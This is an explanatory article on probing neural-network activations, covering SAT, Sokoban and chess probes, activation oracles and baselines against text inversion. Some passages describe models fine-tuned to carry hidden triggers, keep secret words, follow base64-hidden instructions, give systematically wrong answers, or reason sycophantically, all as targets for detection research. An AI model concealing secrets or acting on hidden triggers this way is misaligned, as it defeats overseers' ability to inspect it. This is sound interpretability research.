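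NeuroSAT also solved more formulas when it ran for longer. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, five times as many as in the largest training formulas, it solved under 10 per cent in 26 iterations and 25 per cent when given about four times as many iterations. A table of memorised solutions wouldn't improve with extra iterations. After 512 iterations, the researchers could also decode solutions for 85 per cent of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded graph problems, a type that wasn't in NeuroSAT's training data.

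But these formulas are easy by the standards of SAT solving. MiniSat, a conventional solver, needs just over a hundred elementary inferences for a typical 40-variable formula and backtracks fewer than ten times. So the argument from work supports the claim that NeuroSAT's computation can replace a modest search, but not that the network can solve formulas that defeat conventional solvers. Selsam and colleagues describe NeuroSAT as vastly less reliable than those solvers.

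In the same paper, Selsam and colleagues also trained the NeuroSAT architecture on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. As far as they could tell, the resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, merely memorised the three patterns. Yet it predicted satisfiability with 100 per cent accuracy, and clustering its activations isolated the literals in the contradiction 98 per cent of the time. These scores alone could mislead someone into thinking it had learned to prove formulas unsatisfiable. Recognising a stored pattern takes much less computation than searching for an unknown contradiction, so T* was low.

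### Small boards and difficult puzzles

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and at least as hard as anything in NP. But this classification applies to boards of unlimited size. An 8 × 8 board with four boxes has at most about 38 million arrangements of boxes and player, few enough for a computer to search them all.

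In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a recurrent network that plays Sokoban without a built-in planning algorithm. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board. For each square, a linear probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or that the agent would never do so. The labels came from what the agent later did, so the probe decoded the agent's own plan, which could be a bad one.

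The smallest probes had just 160 weights and were given the activations for only one square, yet they did far better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw board. They therefore can't have got the plan from the visible contents of the square. Beating that baseline is easy, though, because one square of the raw board doesn't show where the other boxes, walls and targets are. On the raw board, a larger probe that was also given the neighbouring squares did much better than the small one, but on the activations it did hardly any better. So the network seems to have already brought the relevant information to each square.

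Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report stronger evidence that the network itself computes the answer in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They made a similar network wait several steps before its first move. The board didn't change, so the network received no new information about the puzzle, but the probe's predictions of future box movements improved. Six extra steps also let the network solve an additional 4.7 per cent of levels. Overall, the box-direction probe had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) follows up by analysing how the network's weights build a plan.

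For chess, researchers can filter out easy problems directly. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the engine's usual search through future moves, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that the full network solved but a weaker version did not.

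The probe predicted where the player's piece would land on the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. It received the landing square of the first move and the network's activations for each square. Its accuracy peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a randomly initialised copy of the network, so the probe couldn't have been working out the move by itself.

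The 92 per cent figure applies only to difficult puzzles that the network gets right. The random copy is also a weak control for the more specific claim that the network looks ahead, because a trained network might get the same probe score by recognising a familiar pattern and recalling the whole sequence of moves. Probing the weaker network on the same puzzles would have been a stricter test, since it also knows many chess patterns but can't solve these positions. Jenner and colleagues rely on interventions to support the look-ahead claim. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far the network looked depended heavily on the position. Learned preferences can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

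Another way to deal with easy problems is to train a probe on them and test it on harder ones. A shortcut that works only on the easy problems should then fail. Mallen and Belrose (2023) did this with language models they had trained to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes still recovered the correct answers, including on problems harder than those the probes were trained on.

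### When language models work out a sum

A probe can also help establish when a network computes an answer. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering, but they could in principle settle on the answer before they start writing. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using chains of single-digit sums such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of variable, layer and position in the text, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing.

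There are so few single-digit sums that a probe could memorise them all. If it could read the two digits in "2 + 3" from the activations, it could learn the result from its training labels, even if the model never added them. The researchers therefore made sure no expression appeared in both the training and test problems.

The table gives the highest accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B at any layer and position, before the model started its written reasoning and afterwards:

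| Problem | Variable | Calculations needed | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| | A | 1 | 35.8 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6 | 100 |
| | B | 2 | 22.6 | 100 |
| | A | 3 | 18.1 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | C (not needed for A) | 1 | 43.7 | 23.7 |

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model works out the values while it writes. The perfect scores in the last column are weak evidence for this, because the written reasoning eventually includes each value, and a probe can then read it off. More usefully, they observe that accuracy rises a few tokens before the value appears in the text. The unneeded variable, C in the last row, never becomes easy to extract, which suggests that the model doesn't calculate it.

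The "before" column supports the conclusion only if the model would have stored a finished answer in linear form. For the final answer to a two-step problem, probes on five of the nine models had exactly the same accuracy, 17.8 per cent. This looks like the score for always guessing the most common digit, so these probes probably found nothing. But for values that took one calculation, the probes were often right about half the time, and reached 67.4 per cent in one larger model, so the models had apparently done part of the work while reading the problem.

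### Quantities that go along with the answer

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely tends to accompany the answer. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that a probe can distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with perfect accuracy from the format of the tasks alone. This can happen because researchers who compare these kinds of reasoning usually take each from a different dataset, and the datasets differ in format.

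*An experiment on hidden cognition* describes an attempt to choose a property complicated enough to rule out such shortcuts. Its author gave the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct short user profiles and asked it to explain a topic. A decision tree determined whether the explanation should contain the word "surprise" or a variant of it:

- For an employed man, the trigger was a doctoral degree.
- For an unemployed man, it was being married.
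- For a woman with a premium account, it was a secure connection.
- For a woman without one, it was being any age other than 45.

Half of the examples met the condition. Before the model had any training on this task, a linear probe predicted the trigger with 74 per cent accuracy, since details such as gender correlate with it. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, the model behaved correctly about 99 per cent of the time and the probe's accuracy reached 100 per cent.

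The author then trained the model to give normal explanations to everyone. About 200 examples were enough to remove the unusual behaviour, but the probe was still about 90 per cent accurate. After 10,000 examples, its accuracy averaged 85 per cent across two training runs.

The trigger is hard only for a linear probe, not in the sense of complexity theory, because evaluating this decision tree takes just three look-ups. The 74 per cent baseline estimates the accuracy a linear probe can reach on its own, so the rise to 100 per cent is good evidence that the fine-tuned model evaluated the tree.

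It is much less clear what the probe's 90 per cent accuracy means. Consider a simpler rule that picks out men who have a doctorate or are both unemployed and married, and women who either have a secure connection or are not 45 and have no premium account. This rule is wrong about unmarried, unemployed men with doctorates and about 45-year-old women with secure connections and no premium account. Given the probabilities the author used to generate the profiles, it would still agree with the trigger in about 93 per cent of the balanced examples. So a model that had lost part of the tree could easily support a probe with 90 per cent accuracy. The author also found the result hard to interpret and called the experiment "quite uninformative", but it does show that removing the behaviour did not return the activations to their original state.

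A 2026 test of state tracking used a baseline that rules out a whole class of correlated quantities. The test used about 4,000 imaginary sessions with a login system, in which a user could log in and out, read, write and enter wrong passwords. Three failed attempts locked the account, and logging out reset the count. The session was always in one of six states, but its state never appeared in the transcript. The small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B processed the transcripts, and a linear probe predicted the state after each event.

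The probe was right 88.6 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common state would give 20 per cent, but a predictor that saw only the words of the transcript reached 76.9 per cent, so most of the probe's accuracy was achievable without the model's activations. A separate analysis therefore covered cases in which the same events could lead to different states depending on their order. For example, a login followed by a logout leaves the user logged out, while the reverse order leaves the user logged in. No method that ignores order can exceed 60.4 per cent here, however much computation it uses. The probe reached 80.8 per cent, so the activations must reflect the order of events.

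But the model didn't seem to count. On ambiguous cases limited to "two failures" and "locked", the probe was right 50.8 per cent of the time, and no other layer did meaningfully better. The more uneventful turns followed the second failure, the more often the probe classified the account as locked. Its accuracy on "two failures" fell from 82 per cent immediately after the failed attempt to 10 per cent after five to eight such turns. This failure wasn't apparent from the overall score because most of the other states don't require counting to three.

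Another control in the same test led the author to report results from layer 18 instead of layer 4. The probe was most accurate on layer 4, but probes there could also learn meaningless labels tied to the phrasing of the transcripts. The score on layer 18 was lower but less likely to come from memorised phrases. An untrained copy of the model scored much lower than the trained one, and its score fell with depth.

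### Features that appear without a purpose

Untrained copies are an important control because interpretability methods can give surprisingly good results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. It warns that probing and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active features. One explanation it considers is that random networks largely preserve structure already in their input.

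A random network can also compute something new. Take two features a and b, each 0 or 1. Any activation that depends only on them has the form

k + αa + βb + γab

for some constants k, α, β and γ. If γ isn't zero and a linear probe can also read a and b, the probe can subtract the other terms to recover ab, and with it a XOR b. A nonlinear unit with random weights will often have a nonzero γ. In that case, the network really has done the step that a linear probe can't do, and the inequality holds. But nobody trained it to do so.

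Trained language models seem to contain many such features. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that linear probes can often read the XOR of two features from a model's activations. The experiments, which began as an attempt to refute that claim, used the language model LLaMA-2-13B and statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Madagascar", along with their negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The probes read activations from layer 14 at the final full stop.

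One of the properties was "begins with Alice XOR contains 'not'", which is true of Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones. It's hard to think of a use a language model would have for this property, but a linear probe could read it almost perfectly. The same was true of the XOR of every other pair of features in the original experiments. Subtracting each group's average activation from the plain and negated statements stopped a linear probe from detecting "not" on its own, but the XOR remained readable. In a later attempt with another model, probes identified Alice's name and the sentiment of product reviews with over 90 per cent accuracy each, but their XOR with at most 75 per cent.

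If models represented every XOR as strongly as the features it combines, linear probes should generalise poorly. A probe for a trained only on examples where b is 0 would rely equally on a and a XOR b, because the two are identical there. When b is 1, a XOR b becomes 1 − a, so the two contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. In practice, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, although one trained on statements without negation had more trouble with negated ones.

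Several explanations might account for the readable XORs:

- **Chance.** Many random nonlinear operations may happen to produce an XOR. The original author tested this by shuffling LLaMA's weights and concluded that chance wasn't enough. Some of the first control probes scored below 50 per cent, because the small dataset had left the training and test statements dependent on each other, so the author repeated the control with 10,000 examples.
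- **By-products of useful computation.** A model may represent "Michael Jordan" as the combination of a first name and a surname, which makes the XOR of the two names readable. For unrelated features, a probe might combine weak signals from many other features that correlate with both occurring together. The author thought this the likeliest explanation, but found it surprising that the combined signal could be so clean.
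- **Interference.** Components that help to represent both a and b may represent a slightly differently when b is present. This systematic difference is another source of the term γab.
- **Speculative computation.** Early layers can't know which combinations later layers will need, so a model might compute many of them in advance. Some would also be useful in their own right, since "not" reverses the truth of a statement.

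*Compressed Computation* supports the by-product explanation with a small network that computes the AND of pairs of inputs. A probe can read both an input and its XOR with another input from this network, but reading the XOR requires larger weights. The weights given in the paper have an overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) about 2.4 times as large for the XOR as for the input. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so a probe that could use either direction will tend to use the one for the input. This would explain why probes often generalise even though so many XORs are also readable.

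A layer can also make only a limited number of XORs readable. A set of 25 features has over 33 million subsets, each with its own XOR. A theorem about matrices of plus and minus signs implies that a layer with 5,120 activations, as in LLaMA-2-13B, can't make all of these XORs exactly readable by linear probes if the features occur in every combination. So the findings about pairs don't extend to XORs of arbitrarily many features.

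The argument from work is therefore least informative about properties that are easy to compute. A successful linear probe for an XOR shows that the network performed one small nonlinear step, which could easily be a side effect of something else. It is much harder to see how interference between features could produce the solution to a formula with 40 variables and 200 clauses.

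## What changes when the probe is itself a language model?

A linear probe predicts one property, which the researcher chooses before training it. A newer kind of decoder is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. Researchers then don't have to train a new probe for every property, but a decoder that can reason may work out answers that the network never computed.

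### Training a decoder to answer questions

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this approach in *LatentQA*. They used conversations in which a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's first message) told a language model how to behave, for instance to talk like a pirate. They recorded this target model's activations and fine-tuned a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In some examples the decoder received only the activations from the user's message, or from the message and the reply, so it had to infer the instructions from their effect on these later activations.

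Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mix of tasks and called them activation oracles. An oracle starts as a copy of its target. To ask about the activations at three tokens, a researcher writes a prompt containing the number of the layer they came from, three question marks as placeholders, and the question. The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At the i-th question mark, the researchers then replace the oracle's own activations hᵢ with

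hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖,

where vᵢ is the target's list of activations at the i-th token and ‖·‖ is the length of a list, treated as a vector. The formula rescales vᵢ to the length of hᵢ, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activations but not their size. The oracle's remaining layers process the result and generate an answer. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the correct answer more probable.

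The training set has a million examples:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it receives |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Yes" or "no" to a question such as whether a review is positive |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answers about the target's instructions |

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on copies of the target models that were fine-tuned not to reveal certain information. In the Taboo test, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time from prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, the target follows an instruction hidden in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The oracle recovered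 the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. Oracles matched or beat the best activation-reading method on all four main tests, and the best method of any kind on three.

### Other sources of a correct answer

The argument from work is that if the probe did very little computation, the network did most of it. But an oracle is as large as its target and runs once for every token it writes, so answering a question can take more computation than producing the activations did. That may be enough to solve the whole problem, in which case a correct answer doesn't show that the network solved any of it. For example, if a layer only copies a small 3SAT formula, an oracle could recover the formula, solve it and report the solution.

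Researchers call it text inversion when a decoder recovers the text from the activations and answers from that text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) concludes that text inversion explains many of the oracles' apparent successes. Oracles are prone to it because context prediction makes up 60 per cent of their training. The injectivity results suggest that activations usually determine the prompt anyway. The paper also warns that an oracle can ignore the activations and answer from its own weights.

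Karvonen and colleagues describe a subtler problem in the blog version of *Activation Oracles*. A target model might encode several clues about a user without ever inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationalities could make that inference itself from the clues in the activations, even if those clues could not be recovered as text.

### Giving the decoder the text instead

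A direct control is to give a language model the target model's input as text and ask it the same questions. This is baselined probing, with the text as the baseline.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this control on six kinds of factual question that earlier work had used to evaluate decoders, such as which currency a country uses. They tested a LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a language model without training it for the purpose. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the target's input from its activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of the target. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average accuracies were:

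| What the answering model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations (LatentQA decoder) | 0.64 |
| Activations (Patchscopes) | 0.38 |
| The original text | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from activations | 0.64 |

Text inversion is therefore a practical way to answer these questions, at least when the decoder has every token's activations. With only one token's activations, answering from the reconstructed text gave accuracies of about 0.3 or lower.

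The tie with the text baseline on these questions doesn't show whether the decoder read the target's internal knowledge or relied on text inversion. Li and colleagues argue that a decoder with access to that knowledge should have beaten the baseline. But the baseline uses the same model as the target, so a decoder that perfectly read the target's own answers would only match the baseline's accuracy.

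When a question is about a model's reasoning, the decoder has more chance to improve on what can be inferred from the text. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle why a reasoning model was about to backtrack, meaning to recheck or abandon a line of thought, at 2,300 moments when the reason wasn't obvious from the preceding text. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 10 per cent of the time. This fell to about 5 per cent after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes the same experiments.

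They then edited the earlier reasoning to introduce a different mistake, but left unchanged the tokens whose activations the oracle read. In 8 of 15 cases the oracle's answer changed correctly, so it was using the activations. But all eight answers repeated a keyword from just before those tokens, which is what text inversion would produce.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports a better result on a similar task. The team includes Karvonen, who led the original work, and Nanda, who supervised the critical tests. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the last token's activations, but 2.10 when given those of the last 50 tokens. The target model, Qwen3-8B, scored below 2.10 when answering from the full text. This is some evidence that the activations conveyed more than the text did. However, the oracle had been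 fine-tuned to answer questions and the text-only model hadn't, so a fairer comparison would give both the same training.

### Keeping the text the same

An oracle that only recovers the tokens where it reads can't distinguish two runs of a target that have the same tokens there but different internal states. Jakkli and colleagues created such pairs by removing necessary information from puzzles. One version might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its area. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning about the complete puzzles and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones.

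The oracle reported missing information in 59 per cent of the complete cases and 57 per cent of the incomplete ones, and its answer was the same for both cases in 53 of the 54 pairs. It never identified what was missing. The oracle therefore seems to have relied on the phrases themselves, although the experiment doesn't show that the activations at those phrases carried any sign of the missing information.

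The same researchers got a positive result by adding a "pirate" vector to a target's activations. At low strength, the target's reply about its day looked almost unchanged, and a language model that read the reply didn't detect the pirate concept. The oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea", so it must have used information that wasn't in the text. But the researchers had added the concept themselves, so the result doesn't show that an oracle can find something the target computed.

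Fine-tuning may leave a similar constant trace in a model's activations, which Jakkli and colleagues suggest could explain why oracles do well on secret-keeping models. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making general chat 90 per cent of the fine-tuning data for the Taboo models. The oracles' success on Taboo still can't come from text inversion, because the secret word isn't in the text. Bauer and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers helped identify reliable ones. In their Taboo test, 46.6 per cent of single answers were correct. When they asked ten times and kept only the 19.4 per cent of items on which at least eight answers agreed, 94.3 per cent were correct.

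### Withholding the activations, and asking about invented facts

Researchers can test how much an oracle draws on its own weights by asking it the same questions without inserting any activations. In usable-information terms, this estimates how well a decoder can predict the answer without the representation.

Jakkli and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models, which often lie about or refuse to discuss topics that are politically sensitive in China. They asked the oracle whether the target was hiding something about Falun Gong, Tiananmen or the Uyghurs. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine trials with activations and in seven of nine without them. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it had learned the censored facts before it received any activations, and its training as an oracle seems to have made it more likely to disclose them.

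Invented facts avoid this problem, because the decoder can't have learned them. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a collection of fictional people with a home country, favourite food and other attributes. They fine-tuned a target on the people's biographies, gave it prompts containing only their names, and asked the decoder about the attributes. The LatentQA decoder's accuracy on home countries depended on how guessable they were:

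| Version of PersonaQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Countries that fit the names | 0.72 |
| Countries shuffled among the people | 0.03 |
| Invented names and countries | 0.00 |

After the shuffle, the decoder's answers about people's attributes matched the original, stereotypical ones better than the ones the target had learned.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the decoder but not to the target. The LatentQA decoder's accuracy, averaged over six attributes, was 0.27, compared with 0.24 when both models had learned the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were guesses. But the scores are not evidence that the target's knowledge helped.

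Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version of PersonaQA in response. For the three open models they studied, accuracy was about 5 per cent with an untrained decoder and about 14 per cent with the oracle. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. These scores are low, but the untrained decoder's score is a reasonable estimate of accuracy from guessing, so the oracles probably extract some facts from the activations.

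They also question whether the targets' activations contained the facts. Their targets answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the fictional people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. Nothing in the prompt "My name is Maria Silva" requires a target to retrieve Maria's favourite food, and if it doesn't, even a perfect decoder will fail to find the food. A failure counts against a decoder only if another method can extract the fact from the same activations. Training faults can also look like missing information. For this reason, *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports no LatentQA scores after an attempt to reproduce the method from its released code and checkpoint failed.

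Jakkli and colleagues compared an oracle with a simpler probe on activations from sycophantic reasoning. They chose moral dilemmas on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed the target model's answer. The target model justified its new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle's AUROC for distinguishing these cases from ones without a hint was between 0.55 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training data, so its score is probably too high.

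Bauer and colleagues attribute the near-chance result largely to poor calibration. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question, but they still tend to give "yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On Bauer and colleagues' own sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of only 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, which was already an AUROC. The explanation would apply if Jakkli and colleagues had calculated that AUROC from the oracle's yes-or-no answers instead of the underlying probabilities.

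Training an oracle from a model that already has the secret doesn't help either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested oracles built on top of secret-keeping models and found that they rarely recovered their own model's secret word. *Activation Oracles Significantly Underperform* found the same for two models with unusual habits. These results are some evidence that oracles don't simply report whatever is in their weights, though an oracle built this way may also inherit its model's training to keep the word secret.

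### Problems the decoder can't solve alone

The most relevant control for the argument from work uses problems that the target can solve and the decoder can't. If the decoder fails when given the problem as text but succeeds when given the target's activations, the target must have done at least some of the computation. This control is hard to set up when the decoder is a copy of the target, because the copy can usually solve whatever the target can.

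A weaker decoder would avoid this, but decoders don't yet transfer well between models. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's activations, its accuracy on the six kinds of factual question ranged from 0 to 0.20, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a Llama decoder.

The hidden base64 instructions come closer to this control. Fine-tuning taught the target to decode and follow them, but the oracle started from the original model. According to a reply in the discussion of the blog version, the fine-tuned model scored about 50 per cent at taking in new hidden instructions, compared with about 15 per cent for a model without the training. An oracle that recovered only the coded string might therefore struggle to read it. But the original model might still decode such a string when asked directly, so the result needs a text-only control before it can support the argument from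 work.

Jakkli and colleagues also gave a target arithmetic problems and asked the oracle which number the target was about to produce. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even for 1 + 1. The target may have been unable to solve the harder problems without writing out its reasoning, but that can't explain the failure on 1 + 1. The researchers note that the oracle may still have ranked the right number high among its likely answers, but they didn't check.

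Bauer and colleagues tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had another language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. All their changes together raised it to 0.435. An oracle that recovers the text of the first part could still answer the questions by continuing the reasoning as the target would, so these questions also need a text-only baseline.

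*Natural language autoencoders produce unsupervised explanations of LLM activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method whose main training doesn't use question-and-answer pairs. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. A description that copied the prompt could also earn a high reward, because the second model could recompute the activation by processing the prompt.

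## Does decoding success or failure tell us what the network uses?

Researchers judge a probe or an activation oracle by whether its answers are correct, which doesn't test what the network's later layers do with the activations. A decoder can therefore succeed on a property the network never uses, or fail on one it relies on.

### Properties that could not have helped

One way to check is to train a network on a task where a property can't help, then see whether a probe still finds that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, in which a network decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. From a large collection of sentence pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 for training. Tense couldn't help the network classify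 these pairs because it never varied. They built similar sets in which every subject was singular or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of pairs from the full collection.

They then trained a small perceptron to predict the property from a network's activations for new sentences, half with each value of the property. No word that revealed the answer appeared in both the probe's training and test data. For a network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence, the probe's accuracies were:

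| Property | Varied in the network's training (%) | Held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this accuracy came from the networks' starting word vectors, which came from earlier training on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied.

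The control probably left some variation, because the rules that sorted sentences by tense disagreed with an existing benchmark's labels about 11 per cent of the time. An artificial task in the same paper avoids this problem. Networks received two strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a later position in half of the strings, chosen at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe detected it far more often than chance. The probe did less well on networks with fewer activations. The likely explanation is that training doesn't reward a network for discarding information it has room to keep.

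Tests on current kinds of model also find properties that a probe can extract but the model doesn't act on. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a language model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer's activations found the right value on 73.9 per cent of these trials, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. After its final layer, a language model usually does little more than compute one weighted sum per possible token. So the probe usually found the right value even though it had nearly the same form and the same input as the model's own output step.

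*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper splits the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The rankings overlap by only about 12 per cent. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

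It can be hard to establish that a property is unused, even in a very simple network. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets, each of which must match the most recent one still open. Probes could partly recover how deeply nested each position was. Removing the directions that encoded depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Stopping the network from attending to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by almost 97 percentage points. Although these results suggested that depth was unused, further tests indicated that the directions for depth and for a related distance measure help determine where the network attends. The network therefore probably does use them, even though it can do the task without them.

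Barez and colleagues don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network's components produce its behaviour.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2025, a group of interpretability researchers argued that the problem affects any method that analyses one layer's activations in isolation. Such a method finds features of the activations, which describe how the activations vary across inputs, but it may miss the features of the model, which later computation uses.

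One of their examples is a layer that helps to compute x² from a number x. A version with six units is small enough to write out. For whole numbers from −3 to 3,

x² = r(x) + 2r(x − 1) + 2r(x − 2) + r(−x) + 2r(−x − 1) + 2r(−x − 2),

where r(z) is again z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The six values of r are the layer's activations, and the next step adds them with the weights 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2. A linear probe can recover x itself as r(x) − r(−x), so it can tell 3 from −3. But the next step produces 9 in both cases. Nothing after this layer can depend on the sign of x, although a probe extracts it perfectly.

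Here, the next step's weights show which direction matters. The researchers were more concerned about large layers. They describe one with 40,000 units that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten units, so every unit contributes to many functions. Later layers might need only one direction from each group of ten. The other nine could still look meaningful because they would respond to related inputs, so the activations alone wouldn't show which one the network uses. They suggest also using information from the weights or from several layers at once.

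A commenter who agreed with much of this objected that we can't get the meaning that safety work needs from weights. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. This is a good reason to study activations on real data, but it doesn't show that the network uses whatever a probe can find there. We can use data to learn what a direction stands for, but whether the direction affects the output depends on the later weights. The commenter also doubted that studying either weights or activations could reveal that a model lacks a concept it should have.

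### Why extraction may matter without use

Hewitt sets the question of use aside because people often adapt networks to new tasks. When developers fine-tune a network or feed one of its middle layers into another system, a property that had no effect on the original output can become important. He therefore regards results about extraction as basic science that applies to many systems people might build from the network. He values causal studies but doesn't think they make other studies unnecessary.

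The wrong answers in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* support Hewitt's point, because a developer who only wanted the right value could attach the probe to the final layer and ignore the model's answer. Ravichander and colleagues also say that probing can inform people who reuse a network's activations, though they leave to future work whether systems built on those activations learn to use what a probe finds. Hewitt's argument doesn't help someone who needs to know why the existing network gave a particular answer.

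### What a failed probe can rule out

We can sometimes learn more about what a network uses from a failed probe than from a successful one, because the layers after a representation are themselves a decoder. If a small probe could read a property from a later layer, then the layers leading up to that point, together with the probe, would form a decoder that extracts the property from the original representation. This decoder would be no larger than the rest of the network plus the small probe. So if no decoder of that size can extract the property from the representation, no small probe can read it from any later layer.

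Suppose a layer copies a hard formula with 300 variables and one solution. If no decoder as small as the remaining layers can solve the formula, those layers can't work out the solution and act on it. They can still use the formula in other ways, such as counting its clauses. Because the formula determines the solution, this later computation depends, in a loose sense, on activations that encode the solution. The argument shows only that the network doesn't make the solution's values available for later steps.

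Decoding success implies less than failure does. If a decoder of the same form as D succeeds, layers of that form could extract the property with suitable weights, but the network's actual weights may do something else, as in the x² example.

Ravichander and colleagues write that a negative result "can be more meaningful than a positive one". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, seems to say the opposite, calling a probe's failure poor evidence that information is absent. Yetman compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but a child who gets stuck doesn't show that an adult would. The two views are compatible, because what a result implies depends on how strong the probe is:

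| Strength of the probe | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the later layers | Layers of this form could extract the property | Little follows |
| At least as strong as the later layers | Little follows about the network | The later layers can't extract the property, unless the search missed a working probe |

Most probes are linear, so they are weaker than the later layers everywhere except near the output. Their failures usually fall under "little follows".

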